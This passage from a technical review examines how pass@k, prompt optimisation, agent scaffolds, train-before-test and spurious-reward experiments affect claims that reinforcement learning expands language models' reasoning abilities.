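| Base model's pass@k | 23.5% | 60% | 78% | 91% | 97% | 100% |

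The base model solved all 29 problems, but this is less impressive given how they were chosen. One wrong greedy answer doesn't show that a problem is beyond a model. The base model solved these problems in nearly a quarter of its attempts on average, so for many of them its greedy answer just happened to be wrong. The selection also required the trained model to succeed, which favours easier problems. If the problems had instead been ones where the base model succeeded and the trained model failed, the trained model could probably have solved most of them in 64 attempts. The result does show that when a model's greedy answer changes from wrong to right after training, this is poor evidence of a new ability.

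### Lucky guesses

Many attempts also give a model many chances to be right by accident. If a question has m equally likely answers, k blind guesses include the correct one with probability 1 − (1 − 1/m)^k.

| Possible answers | 1 guess | 64 guesses | 1,024 guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (a typical multiple-choice test) | 25% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 30 | 3.3% | 89% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 (AIME) | 0.1% | 6% | 64% |

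The arithmetic of random guessing shows which benchmarks can support a large k, although models don't guess randomly and a flawed solution may be more or less likely than chance to reach the right number. On MMLU, *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) found that repeatedly sampling an answer letter pushes the pass rate towards 100% very quickly. Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) give a similar example with numerical answers in *Beyond Pass@k*. The answers to one set of probability problems took only 30 different values, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the starting model in their study, solved every problem within 8,192 samples.

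Yue and colleagues anticipated this objection. Guessing is less of a problem in code, since a guessed program is very unlikely to pass every test. For AIME 2024, they asked Qwen2.5-7B for answers without reasoning and removed the questions it occasionally got right that way. The curves for the remaining 18 questions looked much the same as before.

They also read the solutions to the hardest problems each model had solved (those with a success rate below 5%). On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the filtered AIME set, the base model had one for 5 of 6, leaving out one unclear case, and the trained model for 4 of 6. Most of the rare successes in this small sample therefore seem to have been genuine, and the trained model was no less prone to lucky guesses than the base model.

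Hand checks can still miss errors. One of the base-model solutions that the paper presents as correct is for an AIME problem about 900 residents who own up to four kinds of object. The model adds the four ownership totals to get 1,924, when the sum is 2,024. It later works out 437 + 2 × 234 as 805 instead of 905. The two mistakes cancel, and the model gets the correct answer, 73. One reader might accept this as reasoning because the method is sound, while a strict one would reject it because of the arithmetic errors.

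Wen and colleagues propose CoT-Pass@K, which uses the same formula as pass@k, except that c counts only the correct answers whose chain of thought (the written reasoning) is also correct and complete. In the example with 10 attempts, if only one of the two correct answers had sound reasoning, the score at k = 3 would fall from 53% to 30%.

One study compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-32B at up to 1,024 attempts, using an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model to check each solution several times. With ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up, as in Yue and colleagues' tests. When the reasoning also had to be correct, DAPO-32B kept a clear lead at every k on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. The 2025 problems came out after the base model's training data ended, so memorization can't explain the scores on them. Training made less difference on MATH-500 and AMC 2023, where the base model found correctly reasoned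 solutions within a few attempts, and it made none on Minerva.

The weak point is the checking model, whose mistakes also accumulate over 1,024 attempts. It could mark a short but valid solution as incomplete, which would lower a terse base model's score. Wen and colleagues reduced this risk by reading some of the hardest cases themselves and by reporting results under three rules, which required at least one, most or all of the checks to approve a solution. DAPO-32B still scored well under the strictest rule. The trained model showed no gain on Minerva, which also suggests that the checker doesn't automatically favor that model's style. On balance, their AIME results seriously challenge the claim that the base model can already do everything the trained one can, at least for this pair.

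Dragoi and colleagues instead set a minimum success rate, τ. Their measure, Cover@τ, is the share of problems that a model solves in at least that fraction of its attempts. A model that solves every problem half the time and one that always solves half the problems both have a pass@1 of 50%. At τ = 0.8, the first scores 0% and the second 50%.

Pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ, the share of problems a model solves in at least a fraction τ of its attempts, with weight k(1 − τ)^(k−1) at each threshold τ. At k = 256, about 92% of the weight falls on thresholds below 1%, so the score depends almost entirely on whether a model ever solves each problem. On five kinds of mathematics problem that differed from the training problems, the starting model solved 14.9% of problems in at least 20% of attempts, compared with 22.7% after GRPO. At a threshold of 80%, the scores were 1.1% and 12.0%.

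A Cover@τ threshold well above the guessing rate removes most lucky answers, but it also removes rare genuine solutions. It favors models that answer consistently, and reinforcement learning is generally agreed to improve consistency. Checking the reasoning is therefore a better way to tell whether the base model can solve a problem at all, while Cover@τ is better for measuring how reliably it does so.

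### How the settings move the curve

A large k makes up for some poor settings but not all. Suppose a base model solves a hard question in 1% of attempts under a good prompt, and an unsuitable template stops it from answering in three out of four attempts, which cuts the rate to 0.25%. Its chance of success in 64 attempts falls from 47% to 15%, and it needs about 256 attempts to get back to 47%. The template roughly quadruples the number of attempts needed to reach any given chance of success.

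On easy questions, the effect of a bad prompt soon fades as the number of attempts grows. In Yue and colleagues' controlled runs, Qwen2.5-7B had a pass@1 of 34.5%, about half the 67.6% that Wu and colleagues measured on MATH-500 with bare questions, but it reached 96.2% by k = 256. On harder benchmarks, a bad prompt can still lower the score at k = 256. A better prompt for the base model would most likely have made Yue and colleagues' curves cross at a smaller k, which strengthens their case.

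Temperature changes the shape of the curve as well as its position. At a temperature of zero, every attempt is the same, so extra attempts add nothing. In *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026) drew about 1,500 samples per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures, for four models on code, mathematics and multiple-choice questions. For nearly every question, the model either solved it at temperature zero and did worse as the temperature rose, or failed at zero, improved up to some best temperature and then declined.

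The best single temperature for a benchmark therefore depends on k. Orly and colleagues found that an ideal mix of temperatures beat any fixed one by about 10% for at least some values of k, but that most of this advantage disappeared once they chose the best single temperature for each k. They didn't compare base models with their RL-trained versions, but the result implies that a pass@k curve measured at one temperature understates what a model can do at some values of k.

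Temperature can also affect the two models differently. Yue and colleagues found that base models got worse above a temperature of 1.0, while trained models stayed fairly stable. Training usually makes a model's choices less varied, so they also raised the trained model's temperature until its outputs were about as random as the base model's. Its pass@k improved slightly at large k but remained below the base model's.

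In Zhang and colleagues' tests on 120 AIME problems, the trained Qwen3-4B model had a pass@256 of 58.3%, 61.4% and 59.1% at temperatures of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. RL-Replace, which combines the trained model with its base, reached 67.5%. At all three temperatures, sampling only from the trained model therefore underestimated what the two models could solve together.

A length limit is different because extra attempts can't make up for it. Suppose a model solves a question in 2% of its attempts, always with a solution of more than 10,000 tokens. With Yue and colleagues' limit of 16,384 tokens, it could solve the question at least once in 256 attempts more than 99% of the time, but with Zhang and colleagues' limit of 8,192 it never would. A tight limit may hurt the trained model more than the base model, since reinforcement learning often lengthens answers. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the trained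 model's average response was twice as long as the base model's. Evaluators could check for this by reporting how many of each model's responses hit the limit and repeating the comparison with a higher limit.

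## Optimised prompts and agent scaffolds

A pass@k test uses the answer key to pick out a correct attempt after the model has answered. An evaluator can also use labelled questions before the test to search for a prompt that makes the first attempt more likely to be correct. Most prompt searches score each candidate prompt on a development set, a group of questions with known answers kept separate from the test, although the search for an opening cue described earlier needed no answers.

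### How a prompt search works

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe a search that starts from a plain prompt and splits the labelled questions into a feedback set and a validation set. It then runs as follows:

1. Score the starting prompt on every validation question and put it in a pool.
2. Draw a prompt from the pool, favouring prompts that have the top score on many individual validation questions.
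3. Run the model with this prompt on three feedback questions, and collect its responses, their scores and written comments such as error messages.
4. Have a language model read all of this and rewrite the prompt.
5. Run the same three questions with the new prompt. If the score improves, add the prompt to the pool and score it on the whole validation set. If not, discard it.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the budget runs out, then return the prompt with the best validation average.

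The rule in step 2 keeps specialised prompts available for later rewrites. A prompt that solves only four of ten validation questions can stay in the pool if it is the only prompt that solves one of those four. Across four tasks, GEPA's rule raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 points for always rewriting the best prompt.

### GEPA against reinforcement learning

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO on Qwen3-8B, which had already been post-trained and so is not a base model in the usual sense. They used HotpotQA and HoVer, whose questions and claims require facts from several Wikipedia articles; IFBench, which tests precise instruction-following; and PUPA, which tests whether a system can get help from an outside model without leaking private information. GRPO used 24,000 rollouts (scored attempts) on each task.

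| Task | Untuned prompt | After GRPO | GEPA prompt | GEPA rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| HoVer | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| IFBench | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| PUPA | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME 2025 | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

GEPA's average lead over GRPO is 5.9 points, but 93% of it comes from HotpotQA and HoVer. On those two tasks, GEPA received written comments identifying the documents that the system still had to find, while GRPO received only a score. Most RLVR research is on mathematics, where GEPA recovered 44% of GRPO's gain on AIME and led by 0.7 points on LiveBench-Math, less than one question out of about 123.

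The GRPO runs may also have been weak, since GRPO gained only one point on HotpotQA after 24,000 rollouts. The researchers mostly used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. However, they found a similar gap on a version of HoVer when they trained all the weights.

In *Learning, Fast and Slow*, a follow-up that shares GEPA's first author, Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026) write that prompt optimisation alone typically can't match the gains from updating weights. They alternated GEPA with reinforcement learning, then tested the resulting prompts and weights separately and together. On a hard version of HoVer, the new prompts alone scored 10.6%, the new weights alone 11.6%, and the two together 21.2%. On mathematics, the score rose from 20.0% to 47.2%, and almost all of the gain came from the weights. They attribute the prompts' small contribution there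 partly to the starting model, a lightly tuned Qwen3-8B-Base that was poor at following instructions. Prompt search on base models would generally face this problem, since a detailed prompt is of little use to a model that doesn't follow it.

### Newer searches and weak searches

In *RLPE*, Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 9-billion-parameter model to write prompts for gpt-oss-20b, whose weights stayed fixed. The prompt-writing model was given ten of gpt-oss-20b's attempts at the task. Its prompts raised gpt-oss-20b's accuracy by 16.8 points on a set of puzzles, 12.2 on hard reasoning problems and 41.4 on planning problems with stacked blocks. GEPA did better on the planning problems (50.8% against 46.6%) and on a logic benchmark that the prompt-writing model had not been trained on (65.5% against at most 54.4%).

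These are large gains for a model whose weights never changed, but they required a lot of computation. For each benchmark, training the writer involved scoring 12,800 prompts on ten questions each. This required up to 128,000 answers from gpt-oss-20b, about five times as many attempts as GRPO used in the GEPA comparison.

A search can also produce a poor prompt. Batorski, Kosmala and Swoboda (2025) report in *PRL* that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored between 31.5% and 40.1% on MATH-500 with prompts from three existing search methods. Wu and colleagues measured 72.8% for the same model with no template. Token limits and graders may account for much of the difference, but an evaluator who treated the searched prompts as the best available baseline would badly underestimate this model.

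In *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?* (2026), 17 of 54 prompt searches failed to raise the test score. Thirteen of these were on an instruction-following test where the starting prompt already scored about 91%. Searches raised exact-match scores on HotpotQA, but 90.4% of responses to the starting prompt broke a strict format rule, so part of the improvement may come from better formatting.

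### What a fair comparison holds equal

A base model with an untuned prompt is a weak baseline for a model that has been trained on the task. The GEPA study shows how much the budgets can differ.

| | Untuned prompt | GEPA | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled AIME problems (training + validation) | 0 | 45 + 45 | 45 + 45 |
| Labelled HotpotQA questions (training + validation) | 0 | 150 + 300 | 150 + 300 |
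| Rollouts on AIME | 0 | 1,839 | 24,000 |
| Rollouts on HotpotQA | 0 | 6,871 | 24,000 |
| Information from each training attempt | none | score and comments | score |
| Changes to the weights | no | no | yes |

GEPA and GRPO had the same labelled questions, so comparing them is much fairer than comparing either with an untuned prompt. Their rollout counts aren't quite comparable, though, because most of GEPA's rollouts were validation attempts, while GRPO's 24,000 were all training attempts (500 steps of 48). Neither count includes the compute used to rewrite prompts or update weights. A long prompt also adds compute to every later question, whereas a trained model can use a short one.

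The opposite concern is that a tuned prompt may supply knowledge the model lacks. GEPA instructs the model that rewrites the prompt to include "all niche and domain specific factual information about the task". In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026), a GEPA prompt for command-line tasks grew from 5 lines to 103 and then to 195, with the added text organised as lessons from particular tasks. Some of it appeared specific to the training tasks, and the prompt transferred badly to new ones.

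*P^2O* (2026), which combines GEPA with reinforcement learning on mathematics, argues that its prompts contain genuine strategies rather than leaked answers. Fewer than 300 of 1,980 hard training problems reached the rewriting model, and the combined method beat GRPO by 21.5 points on AIME 2024, far more than a few hundred memorised answers could explain. This is a good argument against leaked answers, but it doesn't rule out that the rewriting model contributed useful facts or methods, particularly when that model is stronger than the one under test.

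The content of a prompt helps show whether it draws on what the model can already do or teaches it something new. One prompt from Singhal and colleagues' writer contains no facts about the problems, only instructions not to guess, to show every step and to do a final check, so any improvement has to come from what gpt-oss-20b could already do. A prompt that lists formulas is closer to teaching. An evaluator could delete the task-specific facts from a tuned prompt, score it again, and report both results.

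Whether such a prompt belongs in the baseline depends on the claim. If the claim is that reinforcement learning was the best use of the labelled data, a prompt full of task knowledge is a fair comparison, because reinforcement learning can also store task knowledge in the weights. If the claim is about what the base model could do before it saw the task, only the version without the added facts is relevant. In both cases the trained model should get its own prompt search, just as it should get its own opening cue. *Optimization before Evaluation* (2026) found that tuning prompts changed the models' rankings.

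### The best of many prompts

Every prompt search keeps the candidate with the highest score, and part of that score is luck. Yauney and Mimno (2024), in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, calculate how much luck alone can produce. Suppose t programs guess at random on n questions, and F(k) is the probability that one of them gets at most k right. All t of them get at most k right with probability F(k)^t, so

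expected best accuracy = (1/n) × Σ k × [F(k)^t − F(k − 1)^t], summed over k from 1 to n

When someone guesses at random on two yes-or-no questions, the probability of getting none right is 1/4 and the probability of getting at most one right is 3/4. With two independent guessers, the probabilities that both do this badly are 1/16 and 9/16. The better score is therefore one with probability 9/16 − 1/16 = 1/2 and two with probability 1 − 9/16 = 7/16, which gives an expected accuracy of 69% instead of 50%. With 100 questions and ten guessers, the best guesser's expected accuracy is 57.5%. Yauney and Mimno call this expected accuracy the maximum random baseline. They tested six compressed language models on 16 multiple-choice tasks, choosing the best of up to 200 prompts each time. The best prompt beat ordinary chance in 255 of 288 cases, but in 56 of those it did not beat the maximum random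 baseline for an equal number of guessers.

The same thing happens to prompts that score well above chance. If t prompts all have true accuracy p, the best one will appear better than p by roughly

κ × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

where κ is the expected maximum of t draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.03 for 4 prompts and 1.77 for 16. Take an invented base model that scores 40% with any of 16 prompts, and a trained model that scores 50%. The true gain is 10 points, and no prompt recovers any of it.

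| Development questions | Best prompt appears to score | Apparent gain from RL | Apparent recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 55.8% | −5.8 points | 158% |
| 100 | 48.7% | 1.3 points | 87% |
| 500 | 43.9% | 6.1 points | 39% |

With 100 questions, luck alone would make prompting appear to recover most of the effect of training. The calculation treats the prompts' errors as independent. But the prompts are all tested on the same questions, so their errors are partly correlated and the inflation is usually smaller.

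Validation scores can greatly overstate the gain from a prompt search. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, ran GEPA on Qwen3.5-4B and compared its validation scores with accuracy on 600 questions that the search never used. With 16 validation questions, GEPA gained 38.8 points on validation in a question-sorting task, but only 19.2 on the unused questions. On a set of banking queries, the gain fell from 18.8 points to 1.2, and on GSM8K a gain of 6.2 points became a loss of 0.9. With 256 validation questions, the two measurements differed by at most 3 points. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) tested a different search method and found that held-out gains averaged about 61% of validation gains.

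The remedy is to choose the prompt on the development set, then score it on questions not used to choose it. In the invented example, the chosen prompt would average 40% on the new questions, and the 10-point gain would reappear. Agrawal and colleagues used separate test sets, so their table doesn't have this inflation. The trained model also needs separate test questions, because researchers often pick the best of several checkpoints by validation score.

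Testing on held-out questions removes the bias in a reported gain, but some noise remains. Hu and Tang found that using 64 held-out questions cut the typical error in a reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. They estimate that measuring a gain of a few points would take a few hundred questions, far more than one AIME contains.

### Tools and parsers

An agent evaluation adds a scaffold (also called a harness), the code that gives a model tools, memory, retries or several steps. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) describes how this code affects a score. At each step, the scaffold builds a prompt from the task, the list of tools and the history. It then treats the model's output as a final answer, a tool call or a malformed string. It also handles errors, shortens the history when it gets too long, and stops the model after a set number of steps.

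A base model can fail an agent task simply because the scaffold cannot parse its output. If the scaffold expects a line that starts with "Search:" and the model writes "I would look up the film's director", no search takes place. A mathematics extractor that reads only boxed answers causes a similar failure, but the evaluator can rescore the saved answers with a better extractor. When a search fails, the agent never receives the document it needed, so the evaluator has to run the whole task again with a more tolerant parser, or with an error message and a chance to retry.

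Most scaffold comparisons use finished models rather than base models, and even finished models' scores can vary widely with the scaffold. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, ranges from 33.6% to 53.6% depending on the scaffold. For Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, the range is only 73.2% to 77.6%. Newer models' scores can still vary widely, however. In *PolyWorkBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 scored 92.3% in Claude Code and 69.8% in Codex, while GLM-5.1 varied by less than one point across four scaffolds.

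Some published score differences are partly noise. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that changing the scaffold moved GPT-4o's score by up to 26.7 points. The test had only 15 tasks, so this is a difference of four tasks, and noise from single runs was about two tasks.

Reinforcement learning for agents usually takes place inside one scaffold, so some of the gain probably comes from familiarity with that scaffold's format, as with boxed answers. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) recommends testing the same models in several scaffolds when the aim is to evaluate the model itself. Testing a trained model and its base this way would show how much of the gain remains outside the training scaffold.

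### Attempts and search depth

*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* varies the scaffold's step limit along with the number of attempts. Its measure, pass@(k,T), is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each attempt allows at most T rounds of tool use. The formula is the same as for pass@k, with correct answers counted separately at each T. With T = 0, it is ordinary pass@k.

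The researchers started with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and trained it with GRPO on 200 HotpotQA questions. The only tool was a search over ten paragraphs per question. They tested the model on 100 questions of each of three kinds. Comparison questions need two separate searches. Bridge questions need a chain of searches, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. Mathematics problems without the tool served as a control. The table shows how many questions each model solved at least once in 64 attempts, with up to five searches on the HotpotQA questions.

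| Questions | Before RL | After RL | Newly solved | No longer solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no tool | 84 | 84 | 3 | 3 |
| Comparison | 82 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
| Bridge | 77 | 81 | 5 | 1 |

The paper concludes from the widening lead mentioned earlier that reinforcement learning expands what an agent can do on bridge questions. On a single attempt, however, the trained model scored slightly lower, at 33.5% against 36.3%.

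The evidence for expansion is thin. If training had no effect, a split at least as uneven as five to one would still occur about 22% of the time. Pooling the two kinds of search question gives ten to two, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 4% of the time. Both results come from a single training run. The mathematics control also moved from 84 to 89 questions after supervised training that included no mathematics.

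The single-attempt scores show how much the baseline depends on the search limit.

| Searches allowed | Comparison, before RL | Comparison, after RL | Bridge, before RL | Bridge, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5% | 8.3% | 1.1% | 1.7% |
| 1 | 27.7% | 28.9% | 30.7% | 27.2% |
| 2 | 31.6% | 29.9% | 34.1% | 32.7% |
| 3 | 20.1% | 28.1% | 35.9% | 33.0% |
| 5 | 18.6% | 27.8% | 36.3% | 33.5% |

On comparison questions, reinforcement learning raises the score by 9.2 points when the model is allowed five searches and lowers it by 1.7 when it is allowed two. The starting model did worse when it could search more, and training mostly removed that weakness. An evaluator who tuned the search limit for each model would find no single-attempt gain on either kind of question.

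The near-zero score in the top row has little to do with skill. Many comparison questions have only two plausible answers, so guessing should score far above 1.5%. The prompt still described the search tool when the search limit was zero, so the starting model probably kept trying to search instead of answering. After supervised training on 200 worked examples, which can't have taught it the test answers, the model scored 26.7% without searching.

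The paper's own explanation of the bridge result also gives reason to doubt that training created a new ability. The paper attributes the gain to reweighting, in which training makes some of the starting model's existing strategies more likely. A strategy that rarely works can easily fail in all 64 attempts, so the starting model may already have been able to solve the five newly solved bridge questions. On those questions, it usually found the first document and then wrote a poor second query. Researchers could test whether the ability is new by giving the starting model a thousand attempts at those five questions, with a prompt that includes one worked example of a chained search.

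## Giving the base model a little training first

An evaluator can use labelled questions to search for a better prompt or to train the base model briefly before testing it. In a method called train-before-test, every model in the comparison gets the same short training on the task, and only the scores after this training count. A model already prepared for the task should gain little from this training, while an unprepared one should catch up.

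### Equal preparation for every model

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, used this idea to study why newer base models score higher than older ones. They tested 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. At equal pretraining compute, models trained after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than earlier ones. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Both gaps shrank to half a point, too little to distinguish from zero. They conclude that the newer models were ahead mainly because they had trained on more material resembling the tests.

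To check the method, the researchers deliberately gave copies of the older models an advantage by fine-tuning them on the task data. The copies then scored 8.6 points higher than the originals on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K. When the researchers then fine-tuned both the copies and the originals, the lead fell to 0.6 points on each test.

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, named the method and applied it to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. The average agreement between two benchmarks' rankings (Kendall's tau) rose from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, the average share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order rose from 76% to 88%. Models also moved closer in the rankings to their instruction-tuned versions. In one question-answering ranking, Qwen2.5-14B was second and its tuned version 24th. After equal training,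 they were third and fourth.

The result of supervised fine-tuning depends on the training data, however. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B separately on 1,000 examples from each of four reasoning datasets. Its MATH-500 score varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset. Oat-Zero-7B scores only 11 points higher on that test than its base model does with its best prompt, so the choice of fine-tuning data could hide or create a gain of that size.

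### Two short rounds of reinforcement learning

Wang and Heckel's alternative needs only one labelled question. It prepares each model in two stages, both with GRPO:

1. The model answers one labelled question 32 times per step for 100 steps and earns a reward for each correct answer. This mainly teaches it the format of the task.
2. The model trains for 300 steps on the benchmark's own questions, four per step, without the answer key. It writes 32 responses to each question, and every response that gives the most common answer earns a reward.

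Suppose 14 of the 32 responses give the answer 12, 10 give 15, and the rest give various other answers. The 14 responses earn the reward whether or not 12 is correct, so the second stage works best when a model's most common answer is usually right.

Without the first stage, training can collapse onto a single answer. When Qwen2.5-1.5B went through only the second stage on a set of hospital cases that ask for a diagnosis, it ended up answering "appendicitis" in 99.93% of its responses. A majority vote rewards whichever answer the model gives most often, so always giving the same diagnosis earns a perfect score. Training did not collapse this way when the model saw the labelled example first.

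The main comparison is between Qwen2.5-Math-7B and models trained from it, including Oat-Zero-7B and the SimpleRL-Zoo model. In previously published scores, the trained models led the base model by an average of 27.07 points. After every model had gone through both stages, the lead almost disappeared, and the base model beat several of the trained ones. Results were similar for the 1.5-billion-parameter models and across four mathematics benchmarks.

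The 27.07-point lead comes from comparing scores that different teams measured under different settings. Wang and Heckel took the base model's score from Liu and colleagues, whose MATH-500 results for this checkpoint range from 0% to 69% depending on the prompt. A better prompt might therefore have removed part of the lead without any training.

They also tested the Llama model that Liu and colleagues had trained on questions joined to their answers. That training had lowered its MATH-500 score to 0.6%.

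| Llama-3.2-3B with extra mathematical training | MATH-500, published | MATH-500, after both stages | OlympiadBench, published | OlympiadBench, after both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before full RL | 0.6 | 40.5 | 0.1 | 9.6 |
| After full RL | 50.0 | 46.3 | 14.7 | 12.5 |
| Gap | 49.4 | 5.8 | 14.6 | 2.9 |

On MATH-500, the gap shrank by about 44 points, 40 because the base model improved and 4 because the trained model scored lower. The trained model still leads by 5.8 points, so the short preparation did not quite match full training here.

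Models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which were trained to imitate its solutions, kept their lead over the Qwen base models. This shows that the two stages don't simply make all models equal. The limit of 3,072 tokens per response could still hide other differences, particularly on AIME.

Since the second stage uses the test questions, a model might improve only on those questions. Wang and Heckel checked this by training several models on 250 of the MATH-500 questions and testing them on the other 250. Accuracy was nearly the same on both halves, so the improvement carries over to new questions of the same kind.

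### Whether equal scores mean that training added nothing

Wang and Heckel conclude that many published gains reflect familiarity with the task rather than better reasoning. But the prepared base model has also been through a nontrivial amount of reinforcement learning. On MATH-500, the two stages use about 41,600 sampled responses, while GRPO used 24,000 per task in the GEPA study. Equal scores could mean that the original training taught the models only the format and style of the task, or that a small RL run teaches the same skills as a large one.

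The test on held-out questions can't separate these possibilities, because a model that had become better at mathematics would also do better on new questions. The control that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues ran has the same limitation. One group of models had learned something from the task data and lost its lead when the other group learned it too, but that doesn't show that the first group had learned nothing.

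Still, the result suggests that the labels in the original training didn't supply much new mathematical knowledge. With one labelled question and its own majority answers, Qwen2.5-Math-7B roughly matched models trained with thousands of labelled problems.

An evaluator could learn more by taking a majority vote over 32 responses to each question from the base model before any training. If the vote were as accurate as the prepared model's single answers, the preparation would mostly have made the model give its most common answers more often. If the prepared model were much more accurate than the vote, it must have learned to solve questions on which the vote was wrong.

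### Rewards with little or no information about correctness

Another way to separate the two possibilities is to remove information about correctness from the reward and see how much of the gain remains. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) did this in *Spurious Rewards* with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training.

| Training signal | What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
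| Correct labels | The correct answer | 29.1 points |
| Majority vote | The base model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| One example | The correct answer to a single training question | 26.0 |
| Wrong labels | A common but incorrect answer | 24.1 |
| Random | Nothing in particular; each response had a 50% chance | 21.4 |
| Format | Any box with something in it | 13.8 |

Training with random rewards produced 74% of the gain from training with correct labels, a difference of only 7.7 points. A reward assigned by a coin flip can't teach mathematics, so the model must already have been able to produce most of the better answers.

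The prompt could account for much of this gain too. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up by the same researchers, reports that just replacing Qwen's default prompt with an irrelevant one raised the base model's score by 19.4 points. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that RL should at least beat ordinary few-shot prompting before anyone credits it with improving reasoning.

Correct labels mattered more on newer problems. On AIME 2024, random and wrong-label rewards each added 10.2 points, and correct labels added 15.3. On the newer AIME 2025, correct labels had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed scores by between -0.4 and +4.5 points.

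Shao and colleagues traced part of the improvement to a behavior they call code reasoning. The untrained model wrote Python code in 65% of its responses and predicted the output, although it could not run the code. These responses were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. Training with spurious rewards (those unrelated to correctness) raised the share of responses with code to 90% or more.

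When the researchers made every answer begin with "Let's solve this using Python", accuracy rose from 49.4% to 64.4% without training, which is 52% of the gain from training with correct labels. The same opening lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score from 41.6% to 22.2%, because that model did worse with code than with ordinary text. Its scores rose during training as it stopped writing code.

Code reasoning is only part of the explanation. When Shao and colleagues withheld the reward from any response containing Python, the format reward no longer helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but wrong labels still produced a similar gain on MATH-500. Wrong labels may work because many are close to the correct answer, or because a response must give a readable answer to earn the reward.

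Spurious rewards mostly left Llama and OLMo models no better or made them worse. Shao and colleagues also tried one-example training and majority-vote training on ten models. Both worked consistently on the Qwen2.5 models but rarely on the others. In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu and colleagues found that one-example training, like bad rewards, works only on tasks the model is already good at, whereas standard RL works more widely.

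These failures limit how far Wang and Heckel's result applies, since their two stages are versions of one-example and majority-vote training. Their method raised the base score of a Llama model, but that model had received extra mathematical training. For an ordinary Llama or OLMo base model, the preparation might fail where full RL succeeds. Part of the remaining gap would then come from the failed preparation, and an evaluator might mistakenly attribute it to better reasoning.

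### Why random rewards can help

Random rewards are as likely to favour an incorrect response as a correct one, so on average they don't push the model towards correct answers. Researchers have proposed three main explanations for why models still improve when trained on them. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of noisy rewards, considers the question open because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings.

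Shao and colleagues point to clipping to explain the gains from random rewards. Clipping is a rule in GRPO that limits how far one round of updates can move the model. With a typical setting, GRPO stops raising a token's probability once it passes 1.2 times its earlier value. A token at 0.80 can then rise by 0.16, but one at 0.01 can rise by only 0.002. Over many updates, this may strengthen whatever the model already does often, such as writing Python. Runs without clipping gave no reliable improvement, although some improved by chance. In the paper's 2026 revision, they write that gains from random rewards can arise without "genuine capability improvements".

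Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, reject the clipping explanation. In their runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens. The model often improved without clipping and sometimes got worse with it. They also calculate that the ordinary part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. That ratio is weaker evidence than the runs, because random changes largely cancel out over many updates while a small, consistent bias builds up.

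The second explanation is that the training brings out memorised answers. In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) found that training with wrong labels raised the probability Qwen2.5-Math-7B assigned to the MATH-500 answers but lowered the probability it assigned to the full text of the problems and answers. Both probabilities fell in Llama and OLMo. They linked the effect to particular layers in the Qwen model and could raise or lower the model's scores on contaminated tests by adjusting units in those layers.

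However, they treated any question that changed from wrong to right after training as leaked, which could include questions the model solved by switching to Python. On the uncontaminated LiveMathBench, accuracy rose slightly, and the same questions improved under correct, wrong and random rewards. Yan and colleagues suggest that this smaller gain came from better formatting and abilities the model already had. Memorisation therefore probably explains some of the MATH-500 gain, but not all of the effect.

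Chen and colleagues propose a third explanation, that the gain from random rewards depends on how strong the starting model is on the training questions. A Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of training with random rewards, but the run then became unstable and its score fell sharply. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B showed no comparable gain. The effect is therefore not limited to Qwen models, and not every Qwen-Math model shows it.

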